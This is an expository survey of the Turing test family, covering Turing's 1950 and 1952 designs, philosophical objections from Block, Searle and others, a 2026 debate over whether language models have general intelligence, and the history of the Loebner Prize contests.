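# The Family of Turing Tests: General, Expert and Human-Verification Versions

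## The imitation game and the three kinds of test that came from it

A Turing test is a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by its behaviour, most often by what it writes. It is named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science. In 1948 he sketched a version in which a chess player has to tell whether the opponent is a person or a machine. In 1950 he widened it to conversation on almost any subject and called it the "imitation game". The term now covers three kinds of test. In the general version, ordinary people hold an open conversation with a hidden partner and say whether it is a person. In the expert version, specialists try to tell a machine's work from that of a fellow specialist. In the human-verification version, software on a website checks whether a visitor is a person or a program.

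All three kinds of test come from a few pages by Turing, though each keeps different parts of his design. Turing never set a rule that a machine passes once it fools 30% of its judges, though reports of these tests often cite one.

### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question of whether machines can think. He thought it absurd to settle this by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", since that would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a party game.

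Three people play the imitation game. A is a man, B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, may be of either sex. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is the man and which is the woman. Because their voices could reveal their sex, A and B type their answers, ideally on a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text over a wire. A tries to mislead C. When asked about the length of his hair, for example, he may reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can protest that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because A can type the same thing.

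Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes A's place as when a man plays A. His criterion therefore compares two error rates. Let *m* be the share of man-and-woman games in which the interrogator misidentifies the players, and *c* the share when a machine plays A. The machine does well if *c* is at least as large as *m*. If interrogators go wrong in 40 out of 100 games with the man, the machine has to mislead them in about 40 too, but if they go wrong in only 15, the machine needs to mislead them in only about 15.

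Comparing the two games helps correct for careless interrogators. They will probably make more mistakes in both, so a gullible panel is not enough by itself for the machine to pass. The correction is rough, since a person might be good at telling men from women by their typed answers but bad at spotting machines, or the reverse.

Turing was inconsistent about whom the machine should imitate. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) lists four pairings of A and B in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely, because Turing later gives the part of B to a man and in 1952 has the machine pretend to be a man. *The Imitation Game* (Bishop, 2010)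 describes the version that most people now have in mind, called the standard interpretation, in which a computer takes one of the two seats and the interrogator says which respondent is the human and which is the machine.

Even on that version, it matters whether the game between the man and the woman still has a role. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called that game a red herring. Copeland replies that it is needed for scoring, because without it nobody knows how many wrong answers count as "as often". Turing's wording favours Copeland. Experimenters have seldom run the man-woman game for comparison, but Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) are one exception. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, they ran 37 man-imitates-woman games alongside 37 games with a machine.

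Typing hides the players' voices, but Turing also wanted to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, and he saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. The hidden players may boast of their strength or beauty, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The machine's answers do not have to be correct. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the answer is 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

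Gonçalves argues that the imitation game is a thought experiment, which Turing varied from page to page as a physicist might vary an imagined case, and that the variations make poor sense as instructions for a laboratory. The text supports this reading well. Turing raised the idea of gathering interrogators and compiling statistics straight away, and answered that he was asking about imaginable computers, not those that then existed. Yet he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his views would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. So he did expect somebody to run it one day, but he left them to decide how many judges and games to use and how long to play.

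### The 70% prediction

Turing gives numbers in only one passage, several pages after the criterion, where he states his own beliefs before addressing objections. He thought that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (the Manchester computer of the day had about 165,000) to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. In other words, the interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

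This is a forecast of how far computers would have come by about the year 2000, not a standard for passing the test. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also treats the five-minute, 70% figure as a prediction separate from the game. Many people have nevertheless read it as the pass mark. In 2014, an event at the Royal Society in London marked sixty years since Turing's death with a round of imitation games, in which about a third of the judges took the chatbot Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, for a human. The organisers announced a pass based on the 30% figure, which Temtsin and colleagues call a misinterpretation. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* still presents the 2014 event as the first time a machine passed.

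The misreading is understandable, because the actual criterion contains no number and an organiser who wants to announce a result needs one. But a fixed 30% threshold cannot replace the comparison with a man pretending to be a woman. A machine that fools the judges in 30% of games falls well short if the man fools the same judges in 45%, but more than passes if he fools them in 20%.

Turing's later remarks support the same conclusion. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. If 30% in five minutes had been a pass, he would have postponed his forecast by half a century within two years. He may have grown more cautious, but the simpler explanation is that he first forecast a partial success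 around 2000 and then a real one much later.

Turing specified five minutes of questioning in his forecast and gave the game itself no time limit, but several modern experiments have adopted five minutes as the standard length. Temtsin and colleagues object that when a judge divides five minutes between two hidden players, neither conversation gets far, and they let their own games run until the judge was ready to decide. This is a fair objection to calling a five-minute result a pass of Turing's test, but the result still has some value, since many real encounters with strangers online last less than five minutes.

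### The jury of 1952

The radio discussion also gave the game a new form. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. Turing took part with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to the summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator. The jury judges one hidden player at a time, over many rounds, and in some rounds the player is a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

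The jury sometimes questions a real man because, if it knew it would meet only machines, it could answer "machine" every time without reading the replies.

Turing said more about the jury and its questions than he had in 1950. The jurors, Gonçalves notes, "should not be expert about machines". They could ask anything, and their questions did not really have to be questions, any more than questions in a law court are. The machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more like a man. The exclusion of experts matters for what follows, because an engineer who knows where programs usually fail can go straight to the weak spot, whereas Turing wanted the verdict of someone who has only an ordinary knowledge of people.

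This version removes B and the comparison. Turing gave no number for "a considerable proportion", and no second game from which to derive one. Temtsin and colleagues consider the 1950 form both harder for a machine and more rigorous, which is plausible because a judge with two players knows that one of them is a machine and can compare their answers. A judge with one player has to rely on a general sense of how people write, and may well give an odd reply the benefit of the doubt.

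The one-player form of 1952 had a precedent in Turing's 1950 paper. He remarked there that examiners already play the game without B in the oral examination, or *viva voce*, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator asks a poet why a summer's day suits a sonnet better than a winter's day would. An oral examiner usually knows the subject, which Turing's jurors were not meant to, so the tests with specialist judges are more like this examination than the party game.

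### Judges, witnesses and baselines

Later experimenters have used many terms for these arrangements. In this report, the *judge* is whoever decides between human and machine, whether a layperson, an expert or a program. A *witness*, Turing's own term, is a hidden player, human or machine, whom the judge questions. In a *three-party test*, as in Turing's 1950 version, the judge questions a human and a machine side by side and decides which is human. In a *two-party test*, as in his 1952 version, the judge questions a single witness and decides whether it is human or machine.

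The *win rate* is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If judges could find no difference, they would be guessing, and the win rate would be near 50%. Two-party tests have no such reference point, because judges may lean towards answering "human" or "machine" whoever is there. They need a *human baseline*, meaning how often real people pass as human under the same rules. Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work by the researchers Jones and Bergen in which a version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games. Real people in the same experiment passed only 66% of the time, so the machine fell about 16 points short of the human baseline.

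Most of the machines in recent tests are *large language models* (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce language, such as the GPT and Claude models. By default, an LLM tends to write like a helpful assistant, which reveals that it is a machine. Experimenters therefore often supply a *persona prompt*, written instructions on what sort of person to play. Temtsin and colleagues quote one that describes an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Another describes the model as not very knowledgeable and pretty bad at maths.

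Whether persona prompts are fair is disputed. Temtsin and colleagues compare them with the Ukrainian schoolboy of 2014, whose age and foreignness may have made judges more forgiving. Turing said in 1951 that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form fixed beforehand would be a gross form of cheating. From this, Gonçalves concludes that a machine specially prepared for the test cannot be a valid player, and that nobody has therefore ever seen a practical Turing test. That conclusion seems too strict. The 1951 remark concerns how to teach a learning machine, and in the 1950 paper Turing describes, without objection, a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes. He also permitted tricks in 1952, so it is hard to find a ban on personas in his rules. A persona does change what the score means, however, because judges will forgive more in a witness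 they expect little of.

### Three kinds of test

The *general test* keeps most of Turing's design, including lay judges, open conversation and a hidden witness. In the online game "Human or Not?", for example, a player chats for two minutes with an unseen partner and then guesses whether it was a person or a chatbot. About 1.5 million people have played.

In the *expert identification test*, the judge is a specialist. For example, a doctor reads two replies to the same patient's question, one from a colleague and one from a program, and has to say which the colleague wrote. The judge has the training to notice a plausible but wrong answer, and the program has to match a practitioner of the field rather than an ordinary person. The best-known proposal is the Feigenbaum test of 2003, in which members of national academies would be the judges. In a related design, the *blind expert comparison*,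 specialists rate or rank the work without knowing, or having to guess, whether a person or a machine made it.

In the third kind, the *human check*, a computer decides whether its user is a person. A ticket seller's website, for example, lets visitors buy only after they click on every picture that contains a traffic light. A check that uses a puzzle like this, easy for people and hard for programs, is called a CAPTCHA, and the T stands for "Turing test".

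| Kind of test | Who judges | Whom the machine is compared with | What the result is used to decide | Does the organiser hope the machine passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test | Ordinary people with no special knowledge of machines | An ordinary person in conversation | Whether a machine can pass for human; for some researchers, how well it could deceive people | Contest organisers usually do; researchers who study deception may not |
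| Expert test | Specialists in the field | A fellow specialist | Whether the machine's work matches professional work | Usually, if the organiser built the machine or wants to use it |
| Human check | A computer program | The human visitors to a website | Whether to let this visitor in | No |

The human check in the last row reverses the roles in Turing's game, so that a machine judges whether a person is human. When a chatbot convinces a jury that it is human, the machine has succeeded and the test has worked, but when a program passes a human check, the check has failed, because it exists to keep programs out.

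A human witness in a general test suffers little if the judge mistakes them for a machine, but a person whom a website mistakes for a machine cannot buy a ticket or log in to an account. The site's owner therefore has to worry about both letting programs in and keeping people out, and a harder puzzle that reduces one error tends to increase the other.

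## What passing could prove: the philosophical arguments

Turing offered his game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, hoping to avoid arguments over definitions. Philosophers still argued over them, and in 1976 James Moor gave a good reason for doing so. He pointed out that unless the game has some connection with our ordinary idea of thinking, it is hard to see why anyone should care that a computer has learnt to play it.

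The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reduces the case for the test to a short argument:

1. If a machine passes the test, it gives sensible replies to whatever the judge says.
2. Anything that gives sensible replies to whatever a judge says is intelligent.
3. So a machine that passes is intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means able to think at all, not cleverer than somebody else. The argument is that passing is sufficient for intelligence, not that it is necessary. Turing accepted that a machine might think and still play the game badly.

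Most of the dispute is over whether sensible replies are enough to prove intelligence. In Shieber's comparison, some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold, which a boy can fake by coughing and staying in bed, because having a cold requires a germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake for an hour of perfect conversation, because being fluent consists of holding such conversations.

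### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on the internal processing that produces behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself. He first made the opposing view, that the right behaviour is enough, as strong as he could. He set aside the human judge, who might be gullible, and supposed that someone could say exactly what makes a reply sensible. In this stronger version, intelligence is a capacity to reply sensibly, so a paralysed person or a clever person playing dumb would still count as intelligent.

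Then he described a machine whose programmers start with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. The number of strings is huge but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A very large team goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how a particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way for the hour.

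Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs:

1. The look-up machine could reply sensibly to anything a judge might say in an hour.
2. The look-up machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a thing produces its replies.

Block argues that his objection to the look-up machine does not count against all machines, even though people program them all. In his view, a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would be using its own intelligence, much as children use theirs even though their parents taught them. When the look-up machine makes a pun, however, a programmer has already thought of that pun in that same conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly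 on both boards, but this is no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block does not require intelligent beings to work the way people do. If Martians turned out to have a quite different psychology, he would still call them intelligent. His argument requires only that at least one way of producing sensible replies does not count as intelligent.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Each further sentence in the conversation then multiplies the number of strings by 10¹⁵. Six sentences give 10⁹⁰ strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰), and an hour's conversation of about 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The programmers could save space by storing a branching tree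 with only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, but if the judge typed half of the sentences, the tree would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

This did not trouble Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one imaginable exception refutes such a claim, whether or not anyone could build it. That seems right as a point about definitions. But someone who has just watched a real machine pass a test wants to know whether that machine might be a look-up table.

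### How long a table could last

Shieber grants that the look-up machine is conceivable, then asks how a judge could tell whether a real machine works that way. He borrows an idea from computer science, the *interactive proof*, in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Any one correct answer could be luck, but the chance that all of them are luck shrinks very fast as the number of questions grows.

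In his example, Peter says that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles the labels on its points and asks Peter which one it was. If the two differ, he can work it out. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right in 20 rounds out of 20 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

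Applying this idea to the Turing test means inferring from a few conversations that a machine can reply sensibly in general. Shieber compares this with throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red very probably covers at least half of the board. Likewise, if a machine could cope with fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, the probability that it would do well in at least 75% of *k* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

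The number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of information, so a table with room for *N* bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ *N* bits. English carries roughly one bit per character. To set an upper limit on *N*, Shieber treats the whole accessible universe as a memory, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows. That comes to about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm is about 670 bits, or some 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if his estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would cover only about 800 words, or four minutes of talk.

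Seven years later, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit by accounting for the speed of light. A larger memory holds more conversations, but an answer stored too far away cannot arrive before the test ends. The two effects balance at a memory about 27 light-seconds in radius, with which the machine would last 27 seconds. With a memory one mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, it would last less than six seconds.

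Shieber's argument can therefore be put like this:

1. A machine that keeps passing tests of more than a minute can almost certainly reply sensibly in general.
2. No machine that the laws of physics allow could do this by looking up stored conversations.
3. So a machine that keeps passing works in some other way, and Block's example does not apply to it.

He does not conclude that such a machine thinks, only that this particular reason for doubting it has gone.

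The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the questions are random. Human judges tend to say hello and ask where their partner lives, and a program with a modest stock of prepared answers could handle much of that. Shieber recognises the problem, noting that an onlooker can't distinguish an honest test from a demonstration in which the organiser picks the questions, so a pass gives full assurance only to the judge who chose what to ask.

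Block also foresaw a machine between a lookup table and a mind. Because people get bored, misread sentences and ramble, a machine that only had to match them might pass with a small table and some conversational tricks. Shieber's limit does not rule out this hybrid, because tricks take little storage. The limit does show that today's language models cannot be replaying stored conversations. They use a tiny fraction of the storage a complete table would need, so most of what people type to them has no stored match.

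### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, made a much broader objection. He imagined himself alone in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and a rulebook in English tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. In premises:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for conversing in Chinese.
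2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and the same goes for any other program.

Searle's conclusion is broader than Block's, because it excludes every way of producing answers that consists only of running a program, not just one trivial way. If Searle is right, a computer could pass tests of any length, with any judges, and show nothing about understanding. *Minds, brains, and programs* does allow that a machine that isn't alive could think if it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain.

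The systems reply has given Searle the most trouble, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists it first among the standard replies. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system, like a single component in a computer, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered by supposing that the man learns the rulebook by heart and works outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but still have no idea what the symbols mean.

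This doesn't quite settle the matter. Suppose someone asks the man about his childhood in English and then in Chinese. The English answer will describe Searle's childhood, but the Chinese one may describe a childhood in Shanghai. His sincere report that he understands no Chinese is evidence about the English speaker, but the dispute is over whether there is also a Chinese speaker. The story is also persuasive partly because we picture it on a small scale, with a man sorting cards who seems to understand nothing. Following a rulebook that could really sustain a conversation would take him lifetimes for a single reply, and it is hard to say how far to trust intuition in such a case.

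Shieber declines to argue with Searle, calling the premise that symbol manipulation can never amount to intelligence an article of faith. Block also criticised the Chinese room, but he came close to Searle's argument at the end of his 1981 paper. There he doubted that a robot would be thinking if it worked out your next remark from a complete theory of your psychology. In 2002 Block told Shieber that this doubt went too far.

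### Evidence instead of a definition

Moor thought that both sides asked too much of the test. Passing it can be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, though it is not proof and the test does not define thinking. We judge that other people think from what they say and do, and a machine that stands up to varied questioning gives us the same kind of evidence. We may reasonably conclude that it thinks, then withdraw that conclusion if we learn something new, such as that it uses a table of stored answers. Moor's view relies on the distinction between having excellent evidence for a claim and the claim's being true, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) draws in slides for a philosophy course.

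Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that evidence of this kind supports only the best explanation of a performance, and he thought the computer's program explained the performance better than intelligence did. Moor answered that intelligence explains it at least as well. Shieber, who reports the exchange, doubts that anyone can rank "it thinks" against "it looks up the answers" without begging the question, but his own calculation rules out the look-up explanation. Stalker can still object that the machine runs a program, but this is a rival explanation to "it thinks" only if programs cannot think, which is what Searle was trying to prove.

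The strength of the evidence depends on how often an unintelligent machine would pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by the chance that an intelligent machine would pass, divided by the chance that an unintelligent one would. If those chances were 80% and 40%, a pass would only double the odds. If they were 80% and 0.1%, it would multiply them by 800. These numbers are invented, but they show why passing an easy test is weak evidence of intelligence.

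Daniel Dennett in effect argued in 1985 that a machine without real intelligence would have almost no chance of passing a proper Turing test. The judge may raise any subject and follow up any answer, so the machine needs general knowledge and the ability to use it in situations its makers did not foresee. Dennett called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defied anyone to improve on it. The idea is older than computers: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes would probably have accepted such a test, since he was confident that no machine could sensibly answer whatever anyone said to it.

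Dennett explained the reasoning with an analogy to cities. If a town has a symphony orchestra, a Rembrandt and professional sport on any day you visit, you can be fairly sure that it is a great city, though none of these things is what makes it great. The check works because nobody acquires an orchestra just to pass it, but a mayor who knew about the check could buy the painting and leave the rest of the town as it was. Developers can similarly prepare a program for the Turing test without making it more intelligent. Dennett was defending an unrestricted examination by a determined judge, and a five-minute chat with a program built for five-minute chats gives much weaker evidence.

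### Too hard and too easy

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the unrestricted test is too demanding. Judges can ask questions whose answers depend on associations that people form without noticing. They can ask how well "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star as a surname. They can also measure how quickly a witness recognises the word "butter" just after seeing "bread", which speeds people up. French's argument is this:

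1. People's answers to such questions reflect countless associations that they pick up by living a human life.
2. A machine that has not lived a human life lacks these associations, however intelligent it is.
3. A judge who has first collected the answers of real people can therefore always expose it.
4. So the test detects human intelligence and will fail other kinds.

Robert French compared the Turing test to a test devised by islanders who have seen only seagulls fly and decide that a thing flies only if their radar can't distinguish it from a seagull. Aeroplanes and helicopters would fail.

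Language models have weakened the second premise. They have never eaten bread, but the association between bread and butter is common in human writing, and a model trained on enough of it will rate "Flugly" as a poor name for a film star. French can partly answer this, because judges in real experiments seldom ask such questions or compare the replies with a survey of human answers. A judge who did both might still find a difference. But that would support French's conclusion that the test detects humanity, and most people would not think the machine less intelligent because of it.

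In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the artificial intelligence researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test partly measures the judge. Judges differ in skill and suspicion, so the same program may pass with one and fail with another. The test also requires deception, so a program does better by hiding any ability that people lack, as in Turing's example of a machine that makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test gave their field the wrong goal, since machines are often useful because they are unlike us.

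Block had already noted that judges could err in both directions, rejecting an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accepting a mindless one. His example of the second error was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in a couple of hundred lines of code. It searched each message for keywords from a ranked list. If someone mentioned their father, it asked what else came to mind about him, and if it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Few people who set out to test the program stayed fooled for long, but Block thought it absurd that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible its judges are.

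Testers can reduce the problems with judges by using many of them and measuring how often the same judges recognise a real person. Neither measure answers the objection that the test rewards deception. Deception is the right skill to test when the question is how easily a program could impersonate a person online, but a poor one for finding out whether machines are becoming more capable. The objection is still current. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (August 2026) reported on an article in *Science* which holds that the focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about artificial general intelligence, years after researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark.

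### Intelligence and the observer

All of these arguments treat intelligence as something the judge measures, reliably or not. Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing instead saw it as partly a matter of how an observer responds. In a 1948 report, he called intelligence an emotional concept and wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

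The usual comparison is with colour. On one familiar view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light, so its colour depends on their response as well as on its surface. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine is intelligent in a similar sense if it seems intelligent to an average interrogator under the conditions of the game. The interrogator's verdict is then part of what makes the machine intelligent. It therefore makes sense that Turing insisted on an ordinary person as judge, because an expert's response is not the normal one.

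This also weakens Block's two objections. Gullibility is less of a worry if the conditions include free questioning and a rival human witness, because judgments made under poor conditions need not count, just as a tomato that looks black at night is still red. And if the standard concerns how actual people respond to machines in the actual world, a look-up machine that could never exist is not a counterexample.

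One difficulty with this view is that human responses change. Someone who met a chatbot in 1966 will be struck by different things than someone who has used one every day for years. Unless "normal" has a fixed meaning, the same program could be intelligent in one decade and not in the next. Some people will find that acceptable for an emotional concept, but those who think of intelligence as something in the machine will take it as proof that Turing, as Proudfoot reads him, is no longer talking about intelligence.

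### The claim of 2026

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They answered yes and declared the question largely settled. They began with Turing's imitation game and a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and they presented current language models as the machines Turing had envisioned.

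Their argument relies on the test less than this opening suggests:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should hold machines to the same standard.
3. Current language models show, across many fields, the abilities for which we credit individual people.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

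This is Moor's position with much more evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates. Johnson, who described the comment for their university, lists three levels of evidence. The first is holding an adequate conversation, which they call Turing-test level. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they do not require because hardly any humans achieve it.

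Not everyone agrees that Turing supports this claim. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, observed that, apart from its title, the 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once, to describe the machine's designer. Turing asked about thinking and never used the term "general intelligence". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* article, after arguing that today's systems would satisfy Turing, slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", though the post objects more to the question the article asks. Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, insists on settling what intelligence is before asking how anyone could detect it.

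In one of the replies printed in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the demand that people and language models be judged by equal standards. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for people's intelligent behaviour. Language models' behaviour can be explained by the mechanism that produces it, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text and know how that process works. He therefore sees no need to attribute intelligence to them as well. In his view, establishing general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

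This repeats Stalker's 1978 objection, and Moor's answer still has some force. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything people say by the activity of their neurons, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. A complete account of how a thing works does not by itself rule out that it thinks. Vannacci's mechanism, "predicting the next piece of text", also describes what engineers trained the models to do but explains little about what goes on inside a model when it solves a new problem. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, told Johnson that nobody yet has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

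The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful case for unequal standards in the Daily Nous discussion. He argued that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation, using everything we know. A quick glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery, but not if you have heard that people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, if we know that a speaker is human and has no hidden help, it is not prejudice to use that information. This seems right, so a machine may have to show more than a person before we draw the same conclusion. The argument does not rule out that a machine could provide enough evidence.

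Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote a second reply in *Nature* and also published a longer version. They argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Their best example is a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The three authors also list things that language models could not do in early 2026, but that part of their case was bound to date quickly.

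Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a warning against judging by behaviour. But they found the difference by observing behaviour more closely, looking at each rater's confidence as well as the rating. A judge in an unrestricted test could ask the same questions and notice the same overconfidence, which is the kind of probing Dennett had in mind.

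## Contests, wagers and harder tests of general ability

Dennett's defence of the Turing test relied on a determined judge who could ask about anything. In 1991 he chaired the committee behind the first public contest. Its members concluded that no program of the time had any chance under those conditions, so they made the test easier. Others later made it harder by requiring longer interviews, or by requiring the machine to have a body or do a job.

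### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, put up the prize on the condition that the committee hold a contest every year and award a prize each time. The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The ten judges and the human witnesses had answered a newspaper job advertisement that required little beyond typing, and none had special knowledge of computers.

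The committee restricted the conversation in two ways. Each witness, human or program, chose a single topic that the judges had to stick to, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The referees tried to define natural talk by asking what one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. A judge could ask whether there were zoos in Washington, but not whether Washington was bigger than a breadbasket. A question about marmosets in Washington sounded odd, but one about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed fine.

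Each judge ranked all the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line across the ranking between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500. The line did not affect the prize.

The committee had planned for six programs and four people, but rented computers failed on the day and only two people could take part. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so reporters could meet their deadlines.

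On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judged Joseph Weintraub's program to be human. A program by Kenneth Colby that discussed troubled relationships fooled two judges, and a program simulating a seven-year-old fooled one. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine, though Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted only two. At least one of them did so because she knew too much about Shakespeare. Seven or eight judges therefore recognised Clay as human, compared with the five who judged Weintraub's program to be human.

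Weintraub's program was crude. When a judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke, it produced a stock remark about the weather and then repeated part of the judge's message with the pronouns swapped. If a judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", the swap produced gibberish. But Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so judges could take gibberish for whimsy. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient, from whom people expect evasive answers. In front of reporters, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing nonsense to see whether it came back, and then repeating a question several times, but the rules forbade both.

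The scoring also helped the programs a little. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown there were exactly two. A judge who followed the instructions and judged Clay to be a machine therefore had to judge a program to be human. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, which leaves most of the eight mistakes about programs unexplained.

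Shieber thought the prize was a mistake. In his view, a prize helps when its purpose is clear and the task lies just beyond current technology, as with the prize for human-powered flight that Henry Kremer offered in 1959 and a team won in 1977. He asked readers to imagine a yearly flying contest that began in Leonardo da Vinci's day. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first one, and because nobody can invent the wing in a year, everyone comes back with bigger springs. In the real contest, Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same approach, on the topic "men vs. women".

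Loebner replied, in *Why a Loebner Prize*, that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test, which scholars had discussed for decades without anyone trying it. That is a reasonable defence of the first contest, because it forced the organisers to face practical problems such as what to make of a human witness who fails, but a weaker defence of holding one every year.

### Twenty-eight years of bronze medals

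The contest ran until 2019, and its best entry each year earned a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. De Aenlle (2001) reported in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* that a program had to fool half the judges in typed conversation to win the silver medal, worth $25,000. To win the gold medal, worth $100,000, it also had to respond to speech and images. Temtsin and colleagues report that conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes over the years and that nobody ever won the silver or gold medal.

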